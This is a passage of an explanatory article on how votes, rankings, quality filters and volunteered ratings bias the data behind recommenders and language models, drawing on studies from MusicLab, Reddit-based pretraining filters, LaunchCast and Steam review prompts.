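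| | Inequality, no counts | Inequality, counts visible | Unpredictability, no counts | Unpredictability, counts visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (random order) | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.005 | 0.008 |
| Experiment 2 (most downloaded first) | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.004 | 0.0127 |

The unpredictability figures look small because the downloads are split among 48 songs, so the average share is about 2.1%. In experiment 2, a song's share typically differed by 1.3 percentage points between two worlds, more than half that average.

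Quality still affected how well songs did. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share of downloads among people who saw no counts. In the worlds with counts, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

Experiment 1 is the better test of the effect of the counts because the order was random. Experiment 2 combines that effect with the effect of placement. Its participants were also 74% female, compared with 36% in experiment 1, although the researchers doubt that this mattered much.

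### Recovering a stable sign of quality

Krumme and colleagues reanalysed the data by separating the decision to play a song from the decision to download it after listening. The counts affected only the first decision. According to MIT News, the percentage of a song's listeners who downloaded it was consistent across the different versions of the site. This makes downloads per listen a much better measure of quality than total downloads. For example, a song played by 1,000 people and downloaded by 300 has six times as many downloads as a song played by 100 and downloaded by 50, but its download rate is lower, at 30% against 50%.

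To test their account, Krumme and colleagues simulated the site with a version of the Pólya urn. A song's chance of being played depended on the appeal of its title, its place on the screen and its downloads so far. Once played, it had a fixed chance of being downloaded. The simulation had one adjustable number, which set how strongly the download counts influenced plays, and it came close to reproducing the inequality and unpredictability of both experiments.

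When the simulation of experiment 2 ran for 100,000 listens instead of 2,500, downloads per 100 listens rose from about 39 to 51, which means that people were finding better songs. Inequality rose to 0.69. Unpredictability fell only to 0.0083, whereas it fell almost to zero without visible counts. So in this model, good songs gradually rise, but much of the effect of early luck remains. Salganik told MIT News that the model gives good insight into the experiment and that new experiments should test its long-run predictions.

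Alex Pentland, who co-wrote the reanalysis, attributed the results largely to placement, because people pick the songs at the top. That fits experiment 2 but can't explain experiment 1, where downloads had no effect on the order and the worlds with counts were still more unequal and less predictable.

The method requires a count of every listen, including those that led to no download. Music Lab recorded these, but many platforms don't release them, and the rate can't be calculated from download totals alone. The rate also describes only the people who chose to play the song. This probably mattered little in Music Lab, because people who played songs with appealing titles were no more or less likely to download them than people who played other songs. It could matter a great deal on a site where fans seek out their favourite band.

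### Planted votes

In Music Lab, the counts changed which songs people tried but had little effect on how they judged them after listening. On other sites, a visible score can also change people's judgments. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, showed this with a field experiment on a social news site where users vote comments up or down. Over five months, they gave an artificial first vote to randomly chosen new comments and left the others alone. The two groups were equally good on average, so any later difference between them came from the vote.

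A planted upvote made the next person to see a comment 32% more likely to upvote it and raised the comment's final score by 25% on average. Planted downvotes had no such lasting effect, because other users corrected them with upvotes. The effect of a planted upvote varied by topic.

Dividing upvotes by views would not remove this distortion, because the early vote raises the proportion of viewers who vote in favour. Labels for good text that are based on upvotes contain the same distortion. A site can make votes more independent by hiding the score from each person until they have voted.

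### How a recommender narrows its own data

A recommender that trains on its own results can lock in early luck even if it never shows users a count. Suppose a site has two videos, and 10% of people shown video X would click on it, compared with 12% for video Y. The site first shows each video to 100 people and, by chance, X gets 12 clicks and Y gets 8.

1. The model estimates a click rate of 12% for X and 8% for Y, so the site shows only X.
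2. The next log contains thousands of showings of X and none of Y.
3. Retraining on all the data lowers the estimate for X to about 10%, which is correct, and leaves the estimate for Y at 8%.
4. The site keeps showing X, and each new log makes the estimate for X more precise and adds nothing about Y.

The model now predicts accurately for the video it shows, but the site is still showing the wrong video. If the model had instead overestimated X, at 15% against 12% for Y, further showings would have brought its estimate for X down to 10%, and the site would have switched to Y. Retraining therefore tends to correct overestimates and preserve underestimates. Showing Y on a small random share of visits, as the invented shop above did with its lower-ranked item, would let retraining correct the underestimate of Y as well.

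In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated this feedback loop in communities of 100 users, adding ten new items each round. Each user picked one item per round, based on personal taste and the item's position in the recommendations. They compared four common kinds of recommender with one that recommended at random and an ideal one that used every user's true tastes. In one set of runs they trained each recommender once, and in another they retrained it every round on all the data so far.

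To measure how alike people's choices became, they paired each user with the most similar other user and calculated the fraction of items chosen by either that both had chosen. They then subtracted the fraction for the same pair under ideal recommendations, because people with similar tastes should make some of the same choices. When the recommenders were trained only once, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then fell back. With repeated retraining, it kept growing for all four common recommenders, and users got no corresponding benefit. The users whose choices converged most tended to be those the recommendations served worst. Recommending the most popular items made the whole community most alike, and matching items to users by their attributes made it least alike.

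These results come from simulated people whose tastes never change and who choose exactly one item per round, so they show that the loop can do damage but not how much it does on a real platform. Logs from deployed systems do show the data narrowing. Baidu's click logs cover only the top results of a strong ranker, so they contain few irrelevant pages. In their comparison of clicks and language-model labels, Yu and colleagues expanded the training data with known irrelevant pages, the kind that Baidu's ranker had filtered out. This made the click-trained models better at telling relevant pages from irrelevant ones and at ordering the relevant ones.

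Hager and colleagues also noticed in 2024 that the models that ranked Baidu's results well tended to reproduce Baidu's existing order. This could happen because of a feedback loop or because Baidu's order was already good, and the log isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

### Clicks and what people say they want

Even a perfect correction for placement and popularity would recover only the chance that a person clicks on something after looking at it, which doesn't measure whether they were glad to have seen it. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would reply to a tweet or stay on it for at least two minutes, and people do both with tweets that make them angry.

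Milli, Carroll and colleagues measured the gap in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). They recruited 806 Twitter users and had them install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each of these, which were shown in random order to keep placement from influencing the answers.

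People rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher than the most recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated the political tweets it chose lower, by 0.18. Those political tweets were much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations, and the algorithm's political content was more hostile overall towards the other side. Twitter's own randomised experiments found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with a chronological feed. A company that looked only at time spent would have concluded that users preferred the algorithm's choices, including the political ones.

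People's stated preferences are also biased. Milli and colleagues built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets they rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side hardly changed. With only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, the researchers could not tell whether people would have welcomed civil tweets from their opponents.

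The participants were younger than Twitter users in a national survey and more likely to be Democrats, and answering questions about 20 tweets may have tired them. The measured differences are also modest, but they are large enough to show that a model trained on engagement learns something other than stated preference, and that the gap between the two depends on the topic. A platform can estimate this gap by asking a random sample of users about a random sample of what they saw, and checking the answers separately for each kind of content.

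### How ranking changes what people post

Milli and colleagues compared two selections from the tweets that people had already written, but ranking may also change what people write. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that ranking a feed by engagement rewards some messages over others, so people who post learn what spreads, and the supply of posts gradually shifts for everyone.

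This could help explain why experiments with feeds have given mixed results. Clementson cites one in which changes to people's Facebook and Instagram feeds during the 2020 US election had no measurable effect on several political attitudes over three months. In a later experiment on X (formerly Twitter), the algorithmic feed shifted some political opinions compared with a chronological feed. Both experiments gave different feeds to different people on the same platform. If ranking has changed what everybody posts, both groups see the changed posts, so comparing the groups can't reveal that effect.

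Clementson's article is a commentary and doesn't measure the shift, but there are reasons to take it seriously. Zheng and Zhao describe creators who adapted to a platform in this way by redesigning their thumbnails to suit a new format. Milli and colleagues also warn that their comparison may understate the algorithm's influence. If people have learned to write what the algorithm rewards, the most recent tweets already reflect its influence. So does the choice of accounts to follow, since people tend to follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them.

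Even a random sample of a platform's posts can therefore carry the effects of its ranking into a model's training data, and weighting can't add the posts that nobody wrote. An analyst can look for signs of the problem by comparing what the same accounts posted before and after a change in the ranking rules, if the platform has published the date.

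## Auditing text collections chosen by votes and quality filters

Developers seldom train language models on a random sample of online writing, because much of the web is boilerplate, code, pornography and abuse. They select pages that look good, often using popularity as one of the criteria. Votes therefore influence a language model before anyone rates its answers.

### From Reddit votes to a filter for the whole web

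Radford, Wu and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-2 on WebText, a collection of millions of pages linked from the forum site Reddit (*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, 2019). A page was included if a post linking to it had a score of at least 3, which OpenAI took as a sign that users found the page interesting, educational or funny. A post starts at 1 and each vote adds or subtracts 1, so it needed only two more votes for it than against it. *WebText Background*, written for WebText's open successor OpenWebText2, praises Reddit for "decentralized curation by design".

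The curators were Reddit users, who were an unusual group. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) note in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* that 71% of Reddit users in 2016 were male and 59% were aged 18 to 29. They also found that 1% of the websites in an open copy of WebText supplied 75% of its documents, and that large British and American news sites supplied the most.

For GPT-3, OpenAI extended this choice to the rest of the web. It trained a classifier to distinguish Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages from random pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive. It then favoured the Common Crawl pages that most resembled the first group.

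*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduced DCLM, an open filter that many later projects have reused. The filter is a classifier trained to distinguish "good" examples from "bad" ones, which are random web pages. Half of the 200,000 good examples come from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic dataset of instructions and answers. The other half come from Explain Like I'm Five (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Li and colleagues took the question and the highest-scoring answer from each thread with at least three comments and a top answer score of at least 5, choosing the longest answer if there was a tie. The classifier scores every page in the pool, and the top 10% are kept.

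Since the classifier never compares a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one, it probably learns less about what voters like than about how a forum explanation differs from an ordinary web page. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, give the score that an ideal classifier of this kind would assign to a text:

score = p(good) / (p(good) + p(web))

Here p(good) is how common such a text is among the good examples, and p(web) is how common it is on the web. Suppose question-and-answer pages make up 80% of the good examples and 5% of the web, while news articles make up 1% of the good examples and 10% of the web. If the classifier could see only the format, it would give question-and-answer pages a score of 0.80/0.85 = 0.94 and news articles 0.01/0.11 = 0.09, however accurate the news was. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) found a similar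 pattern using DCLM's good examples. Many well-written, informative texts scored about zero, and the paper suggests that the classifier had learned to treat the news article format as a sign of low quality.

### How recent collections choose their text

Recent quality filters still use highly voted forum answers. *GneissWeb* (2025) applies the DCLM classifier alongside one of its own, and *MiniCPM4* (2025) includes OpenHermes and ELI5 among its good examples. *Olmo 3* (2025) adds two sets of chatbot conversations to those two sources, sorts pages into 24 topics, and ranks each page only against others in its topic.

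Other filters replace voters with a language model. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes how Llama 3 graded 450,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value to build the FineWeb-Edu collection. A classifier trained on those grades then removed about 92% of the text. This method doesn't rely on Reddit's voters, but it still confuses style with quality. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) reports that an educational-quality classifier gives a text a higher score after it is rephrased in the style of Wikipedia. Some developers apply both kinds of filter. The web text in *IMU-1* (2026) had to pass the DCLM filter and then the FineWeb-Edu filter.

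Two reports from late 2026 go beyond a single score with a single cut-off. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) scores factual accuracy separately from engagement and teaching structure, and keeps the 16% of documents above the median on all three. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) sorts pages into twenty quality tiers and repeats the better tiers more often in training. Beam's developers also trained their own classifier, which matched the performance of DCLM's on general web text with about a quarter less computing.

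### What filtering gains

Li and colleagues measured the benefit by training models with seven billion parameters on differently filtered text, with everything else the same. Each score below is an average over 22 tests, on a scale where random guessing gets 0 and a perfect result gets 100.

| "Good" examples used to train the filter | Score |
|---|---|
| No classifier | 38.3 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 |
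| Pages linked in popular Reddit posts | 34.7 |
| Wikipedia, Reddit-linked pages and books | 37.5 |
| OpenHermes and top ELI5 answers | 41.0 |

With better training settings, the OpenHermes and ELI5 filter raised accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from 25.5% to 38.3%. Guessing gets 25%, so the model trained without the filter barely beat chance. When Li and colleagues removed overlaps with MMLU from the filtered text and retrained a model, its score rose slightly, from 51.8% to 52.7%, so leaked exam questions don't explain the high scores.

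Selecting pages by popularity alone worked poorly. The filter trained on Reddit-linked pages did worst, and the one that imitates GPT-3's filter did slightly worse than no classifier, though Li and colleagues could not explore how much results vary between identical runs. Selecting pages from the websites that other sites link to most was no better than taking a random sample.

The gains may also be narrower than they look. Nait Saada and colleagues trained small models on text filtered using several sets of good examples, including OpenHermes and ELI5. Stricter filtering generally improved the models' answers to school science questions, but beyond a certain point it made them worse at predicting the good examples themselves. With two of the sets, the strictest filters left them worse at this than a model trained on unfiltered text. They conclude that filtering helps by removing bad text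 and by matching the training data to the benchmarks. That is a strong reason to filter the training data for a model meant for exam-style questions, but a weaker one if its users will bring it poems, local news or informal speech.

### Which schools' writing scored well

Gururangan and colleagues wanted to know whose writing such a filter excludes. They rebuilt GPT-3's filter from OpenAI's description and used it to score 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. Each score is the estimated probability that an article is "high quality". They then matched 968 of the schools to census and education records and estimated how each characteristic related to a school's average score, holding the others constant.

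| Difference between schools | Difference in average score (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| County entirely urban instead of entirely rural | +6.9 |
| 17 points more adults with a college degree | +1 |
| Home values twice as high | +1 |
| Four times as many students | +1 |
| Public instead of private | +1.5 |

Each effect is modest, but they add up. By these estimates, a school would score about 12 points higher than another if its county were 80 percentage points less rural, its area's share of college graduates were 50 percentage points higher, and its home values and enrolment were both four times as high. All the characteristics together explain only 14% of the variation between schools. The sample covers only schools that used one website template, and the regression did not account for article topic. In a separate analysis of 10,000 opinion pieces, articles about Donald Trump and the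 election scored 35 points higher than articles about food. Articles that used "I", "we" or "you" scored 5 points lower than those that did not.

Perhaps students at richer, urban schools simply write better articles. Gururangan and colleagues therefore compared the filter's scores with other measures of quality:

- **Factual reliability.** They scored 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and 7,700 from outlets rated as unreliable, and found no significant difference between the two sets of scores. With so many articles, the test would probably have detected any sizeable difference.
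- **Exam marks.** Among 12,100 essays from an English exam, the correlation between the filter's score and the examiner's mark was only 0.12. The essay question predicted the filter's score far better. Essays about advertising scored very high, while essays about travelling in groups, which invite personal stories, scored low.
- **Literary prizes.** Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction.

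So the filter mostly measured resemblance to news, reference works and prose books. Gururangan and colleagues didn't train a language model on the selected text, so their results show which writing the filter tends to reject but not how much worse a model performs without it.

### Pronouns that change with the date

Selection can also create false correlations in the text that remains. McMilin (2022), in *Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models*, asks readers to guess the gender of someone born in 1801. For a random person, "male" and "female" are equally good guesses. For a person with a Wikipedia page, "male" is a better guess, because few women of that time had the resources to become famous enough to have a page. Having a page is a collider because gender and date of birth both affect it. A model whose only training text about people comes from Wikipedia can therefore learn,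 falsely, that most people in the past were men.

McMilin (2022), in *Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models*, tested for this link by giving two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, sentences with no clue to gender, such as "In 1953, ___ was a teenager", and recording the probability of each pronoun in the blank. For years from 1801 to 2011, the probability of a female pronoun rose with the year in the sentence, with a correlation of 0.83 for BERT and 0.76 for RoBERTa. The probability also tended to be higher for countries with more equality between men and women.

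Another of McMilin's tests concerns selection by votes, since RoBERTa's training data included pages from popular Reddit links and BERT's did not. When McMilin added the names of Reddit forums to the sentences, ordered by their share of female commenters, the link between forum and pronoun was roughly five to ten times as strong in RoBERTa as in BERT. This evidence is suggestive but weak, because some forum names are not neutral to begin with and RoBERTa was also trained on other text that BERT was not. McMilin calls for more robust testing.

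Neither more text selected in the same way nor a larger model will correct the link. The 2024 revision of *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks* (2022) extends the tests to models as recent as GPT-4 Turbo Preview, and finds that model size made little difference across a thousandfold range. Post-training, including on human feedback, mattered more. McMilin explains that one can recover the true probabilities from selected data alone only if selection is independent of the answer, given the text. Here gender affects both the pronoun and a person's chance of being written about, so a correction needs outside information, such as a census.

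The link between dates and pronouns can at least show when a model is guessing. McMilin put an early and then a late date into the same sentence and checked whether the pronoun probabilities changed. In a sentence where a doctor tells a man that he would be at risk without a vaccination, they changed by at most 0.3 percentage points in six models. When "someone" replaced "the man", they changed by 3.6 to 41.3 points. Over a full set of such sentences, McMilin could tell those that determine the pronoun from those that don't about 85% of the time with the best models, but 62% of the time with GPT-4, where chance would give 50%.

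### Counting a win only for the later answer

Some distortions are easier to prevent while collecting the data. An early forum answer has more time to gather votes, and its lead then attracts more votes. ELI5 records answers and scores but not the times needed to correct for this, so DCLM's good examples probably include some answers that scored well because they were posted early.

Stanford researchers built the Human Preferences dataset to train reward models, which score a language model's answers. It contains 385,000 pairs of answers from 18 Reddit forums. To deal with the head start that earlier answers have, the researchers counted an answer as preferred only if it was posted later than the other and still scored higher. Suppose one answer is posted at 9:00 and reaches a score of 20, and another is posted at noon and reaches 35. The pair is included because the later answer scored higher.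 If the scores were reversed, the pair would be excluded, because the earlier answer might owe its lead to timing.

The rule makes the preferred answer in the data almost always the later one, so a model could learn to treat signs of lateness, such as a remark that corrects earlier replies, as signs of helpfulness. An analyst could check for this by asking people to judge a random sample of pairs, including ones the rule excludes, with scores and times hidden.

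Stanford's documentation lists other distortions that the rule does not remove. Voters can see the current score, and the experiment with planted votes showed that this sways them. Voters are also disproportionately male, Western and English-speaking, and they may prefer a wrong answer. The researchers started from each forum's 1,000 most popular posts and searched for similar ones, so questions that attracted little interest are scarce. What counts as a good answer varies by forum, so a model trained on cooking answers does poorly on questions about cars.

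### Auditing a collection step by step

1. **Name the source of the labels.** Write down who or what chose the good examples, what served as bad examples, and where the cut-off lies. For DCLM, the answer is voters on one Reddit forum and a synthetic dataset, set against random web pages, with the top 10% kept.

2. **Compare kept with discarded text.** This requires saving a random sample of what the filter throws away. Work out the share kept for each website, group of writers and topic, and then for each group within a topic. Suppose a filter keeps 30% of articles on politics and 5% of articles on school events, whoever wrote them. If 60% of urban schools' articles and 20% of rural schools' articles are about politics, it keeps 20% of the urban articles and 10% of the rural ones. Topic explains the whole gap, and ranking pages within topics, as *Olmo 3* does, would close it. If a gap remains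 within topics, style is a likely cause, and rescoring the same passages after rewriting them in another style will test that. The analyst should also score texts that differ in the quality the developers actually want, such as factual reliability.

3. **Retrain a small model with the filter changed.** Keep the model, the settings and the amount of text the same, and train one version on filtered text and another on a random sample of the unfiltered pool. A third version can isolate the effect of votes by replacing the top-scoring ELI5 answers with random answers from the same threads. Li and colleagues found that a model with 412 million parameters, which takes 26 hours on one H100 chip, ranked ten ways of selecting data much as a seven-billion-parameter model did, with a correlation of 0.84. The larger model takes 3,700 hours. A model with 1.4 billion parameters takes 240 hours and raised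 the correlation to 0.96. Repeating each run with a different random seed shows how large a difference chance can produce.

4. **Compare the models on more than benchmarks.** Measure how well each one predicts held-out text from the discarded pile, separately for each group and topic, and run McMilin's date test on both. Benchmarks need some care at this size. In Li and colleagues' main setup, every model of about a billion parameters scored around 25% on MMLU, the same as guessing, so a small model's MMLU score can't show whether a filter helped.

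## Finding out who rated and who stayed silent

The forum votes that help select training text come from the few readers who bother to vote, and ratings and reviews also come from volunteers. Companies have occasionally asked people for opinions they had not volunteered, or changed how they ask. Comparing the answers shows how much volunteered ratings differ from the rest.

### Why people rate

People select themselves when they decide what to buy and again when they decide whether to review it. Hu, Pavlou and Zhang, who developed much of this account, found that product ratings typically form a J shape, which *Less Can Be More* (2023) describes as mostly top marks with a small number of very bad ones. The two decisions can produce this shape together. In an invented example, people who would like a blender are more likely to buy it. Half of the buyers with a one-star or five-star opinion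 then review it, compared with 10% of those with a two-star or four-star opinion and 5% of those in the middle.

| Stars the person would give | Everyone | Buyers | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | 200 | 40 | 4 |
| 3 | 400 | 120 | 6 |
| 4 | 200 | 120 | 12 |
| 5 | 100 | 80 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 380 | 72 |
| Average | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.9 |

If every buyer reviewed the blender, the average would fall from 3.9 to 3.5, but no further, because people who didn't buy it have nothing to review. The 3.5 is the right figure for similar buyers in future, but a shop that wants to recommend the blender to everybody needs the average for everybody, which is 3.0.

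The mix of reviewers also changes over time. Li and Hitt showed that early buyers differ from later ones. A band's fans may buy its album in the first week and give it five stars, while casual listeners come later and give it four. The average rating falls even though the album hasn't changed, and a model that uses the date of each rating could learn that albums get worse with age.

Earlier ratings can influence who posts next. *Ask More, Hear Less* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports that Moe and Schweidel found that posting responds to the ratings already on display and that a core of active reviewers can shape how opinion develops. The planted votes described above changed how people judged a comment, but this effect may change who speaks up without changing anyone's opinion. Other work has found that people are more likely to post when a product differs from what they expected. A very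 high average raises expectations, so it could bring out disappointed customers.

### What Yahoo's listeners thought of random songs

Yahoo's LaunchCast was an internet radio service that chose songs for each listener partly from the listener's own ratings. In August and September 2006, researchers invited its American users to take a survey, then asked each participant to rate ten songs drawn at random from a fixed set of 1,000. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) compares these ratings with those the same 5,400 people had already chosen to give to songs in the same set.

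High ratings were common among the songs people had chosen to rate, but the number of four- and five-star ratings was "many times lower" among the random songs. The paper shows both distributions of ratings as bar charts without percentages, but a simulation by Schnabel and colleagues gives some idea of the scale. They took the true ratings for their simulated film table from later work by Marlin and Zemel. Their figures imply that about 8% of those true ratings were fours or fives, compared with 56% of the ratings people had entered on MovieLens.

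The gap came mainly from which songs people had rated, rather than from people giving lower marks when a researcher asked. Marlin and colleagues checked this with about 1,700 cases in which someone had rated the same song once by choice and once at a researcher's request, and the two ratings agreed well.

Huang, Oosterhuis and colleagues (2024) warn in *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* that higher ratings for the songs people chose to rate don't prove that people prefer to rate what they like. If popular songs are also better liked, and people rate popular songs more often whatever they think of them, the chosen ratings will still be higher. But popularity can't be the whole explanation here, because it wouldn't make the chosen ratings of a single song differ from its random ones, and Marlin and colleagues found large differences within songs too. The median difference was 0.875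 bits, on a scale where 0 means that a song's two distributions are identical, and the chosen and random ratings of a song at that level had visibly different shapes.

Two other explanations remain, and both probably contributed. LaunchCast played people more of what they liked, so they had more chances to rate it. Their opinion of a song also affected whether they rated it, according to their own survey answers:

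| Opinion of the song | Rate it very often | Rate it often | Rate it less often or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 78% | 12% | 10% |
| Don't like | 64% | 23% | 13% |
| Neutral | 37% | 27% | 37% |
| Like | 73% | 25% | 2% |
| Love | 94% | 5% | 1% |

Listeners were most likely to rate songs they loved and least likely to rate songs they felt neutral about. *Recommender Systems* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2011) calls this the apathy effect and attributes it to the design of the music player. Rating was the only way to control which songs came up, so listeners had a reason to rate songs they hated as well as songs they loved. On a site where ratings have no such use, people may not bother to rate what they dislike. For example, Airbnb guests are more likely to leave a review after a good stay, and about 90% of YouTube's ratings were the maximum when the site still used stars. Analysts therefore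 can't assume that rating habits found on one site hold on another.

The random ratings are also affected by selection. The people who gave them had clicked on a link to join the study and had already rated at least ten of the songs, and every song had at least 500 ratings on LaunchCast, so the study provides little evidence about people who never rate anything or about obscure music. *Response Aware Model-Based Collaborative Filtering* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2012) describes the public version of the data, which has 311,704 chosen ratings and 54,000 random ones. Researchers still train models on the chosen ratings and test them on the random ones.

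### A review prompt on Steam

A platform could reduce silence by asking more people for their opinion. Steam, a leading store for PC games, did this on October 30, 2019, when its owner, Valve, began asking people inside its app whether they would like to review a game they had recently played. Each review shows whether the player recommends the game and how long they had played when they wrote it. Players posted about 17,000 reviews a day before the change and roughly four times as many afterwards.

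Chen and colleagues studied 21.6 million Steam reviews of 315 popular games. Valve doesn't publish when the review prompt appears, so they looked for its timing in the data. Before the prompt launched, players wrote 3,255 reviews at 179 minutes of play and 3,390 at 180 minutes. After the launch, the counts were 2,316 and 11,163. The prompt therefore seems to appear after three hours of play, with further prompts later.

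People who have played for slightly less than three hours are probably much like those who have played for slightly more, so a sudden difference between their reviews that appeared only after the launch is good evidence of the prompt's effect. After the launch, the half hour above the threshold had 4.25 times as many reviews as the half hour below it, compared with 0.97 times before. The share of positive reviews jumped by 7.4 percentage points at the threshold, 6.6 points more than before the launch. Chen and colleagues estimate that about 96% of the extra reviews were positive, compared with 86% of those written just below the threshold. The reviews just above it also tended to be shorter, and the reviewers had less history on Steam.

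The prompt had a larger effect on how the score responded to change. Chen and colleagues used reviews from the first two hours of play as a reference, since people write them before the prompt appears. They then measured how much of a game's monthly rise or fall in this early score carried over to later reviews. The table compares reviews written at two to three hours of play, just below the threshold, with those written at three to four hours.

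| | Just below, before launch | Just below, after | Just above, before launch | Just above, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the early score's movement that carried over | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Correlation with the early score, all reviews | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Correlation with the early score, 20 reviews a month | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Downturns in which a fixed label would have dropped | 47% | 41% | 42% | 12% |

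If the positive share of early reviews fell by 10 points in a month, the positive share of reviews just above three hours typically fell by 7.3 points before the launch but only 1.8 points after it.

### Information in the reviews and movement in the score

A smoke alarm can stay silent because its sensor is poor or because someone has set it to react only to thick smoke. Chen and colleagues make the same distinction for ratings. Sensitivity, or what a rating "knows", is how well the reviews distinguish a real change from ordinary variation. The criterion is how much evidence the display needs before it reacts, and it determines what the rating "shows".

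The score moved less partly because it was already close to 100%. Suppose a game has 85 positive reviews for every 15 negative ones, and the negative ones double. Its score falls from 85% to 74%. If another game starts with 94 positive reviews for every 6 negative ones and its negative ones also double, its score falls only from 94% to 89%. For small changes, the rule is:

change in score ≈ R × (1 − R) × change in ln(positive reviews / negative reviews)

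R × (1 − R) shrinks as R, the share of positive reviews, approaches 1. Steam changes a game's label at fixed scores, including 95%, 80% and 70%. If complaints double for two games, one may fall below 80% and get a lower label while the other keeps its label.

About half of the lost movement came from the ceiling at 100%, and the rest from a weaker response among the people who answered the prompt. In each game's worst months, the positive share was 6.7 points lower than in other months among reviews just below the threshold, but only 0.9 points lower among the extra reviews. After allowing for the ceiling, the drop among the extra reviews was about half as large as the drop just below the threshold, though the margin of error runs from about a fifth as large to equally large.

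Yet the reviews as a whole lost little information. When Chen and colleagues compared equal numbers of reviews, the correlation with the early score fell by 0.09 more above the threshold than below it, though the margin of error around that difference just reached zero. With all the reviews included, the difference was 0.03, indistinguishable from zero. Each prompted review was less informative about change, but there were many more of them, which reduced the noise.

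The labels reacted much less. Chen and colleagues reconstructed the 30-day score that Steam's shoppers see. Before the launch, a game's label dropped in 38% of the months when the early score had fallen by at least ten points and in 10% of calm months. After the launch, it dropped in 9% of the months with such a fall and in 3% of calm months. A more sensitive rule could detect 27% of the downturns, but it would give a false alarm in 10% of calm months. None of the rules they tried clearly detected more downturns than the label did at the same false alarm rate.

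The downturns in this analysis are changes in what new players thought, and they don't necessarily mean that a game broke. When developers publicly admitted a failure, such as an outage or lost progress, the early score did not fall. The score over all reviews did fall relative to quiet periods, by 2.9 points for failures after the launch and 1.0 for those before it. Only 25 failures after the launch were usable, but they suggest that serious faults still show up in that score. This makes sense because failures mainly bring in complaints, and the prompt had added far more praise than complaints.

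The effect on comparisons between games was small at first. With 50 reviews per game, the correlation between players' scores and critics' scores on Metacritic was 0.42 before the launch and 0.41 after it. With 200 reviews per game, it fell from 0.42 to 0.39, and by 2021–22 it was 0.35. Chen and colleagues do not attribute the later decline to the prompt, since games can change while critics' scores mostly stay fixed.

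### Why asking more people is not a plain cure

Steam's prompt reaches only people who have played a game for three hours, so it adds opinions mainly from those who liked the game enough to continue. It reduces self-selection in who bothers to write, but not in who is still playing.

Chen and colleagues summarise a 2025 study by Gao and colleagues that found a similar pattern among hotels that joined a TripAdvisor program for requesting reviews. The number of reviews rose by 34.3% and the average rating by 0.151 stars. Reviews became 16.9% shorter and described specific details less often. Unprompted reviews fell by 15.5%, so some of the new reviews may have replaced ones that guests would have written anyway. There was less sign of replacement on Steam, where the number of long reviews rose by 39% in the range from three to ten hours of play, though it might have risen further without the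 prompt.

Some other requests for reviews have made ratings more representative. Emails to customers brought in reviews from people with moderate experiences, who seldom write on their own, and made ratings less extreme. Emailing every buyer in the blender example would also help. So it matters whom the platform asks and when. Asking a random sample of all buyers, including those who returned the product, is much more useful than asking a larger number who kept it.

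The analyst also needs to know which reviews followed a request. Steam's public data don't mark them, so Chen and colleagues had to infer the threshold. They suggest that a platform could use all its reviews to report how good a product is, and only the unprompted ones to report whether the product has changed. They have not tested this approach, and it could encourage manipulation or introduce new selection.

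### Discounting the raters' leanings

Another approach is to accept whoever turns up and estimate how their leanings affect their ratings. Community Notes, on the social network X, lets volunteers write notes that correct or add context to posts. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, give the model that X uses to decide which notes to publish:

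rating = μ + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's leaning × note's leaning)

μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful. Leanings can be positive or negative, so the last term raises the rating when the rater and the note lean the same way and lowers it when they lean in opposite directions. The basic rule is to publish a note if its helpfulness is above 0.4 and its leaning is between −0.5 and 0.5.

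Suppose 80 raters have a leaning of +1 and 20 have a leaning of −1, and all are equally lenient, with μ and leniency adding up to 0.2. The larger group all rate note A as helpful and the smaller group all rate it as not helpful, so its average rating is 0.8. In the model, the note's helpfulness and leaning must satisfy both 0.2 + helpfulness + leaning = 1 and 0.2 + helpfulness − leaning = 0. This gives a helpfulness of 0.3 and a leaning of 0.5, so X does not publish the note. Both groups give note B an average rating of 0.7. Its helpfulness is 0.5 and its leaning is 0, so X publishes it despite its lower average.

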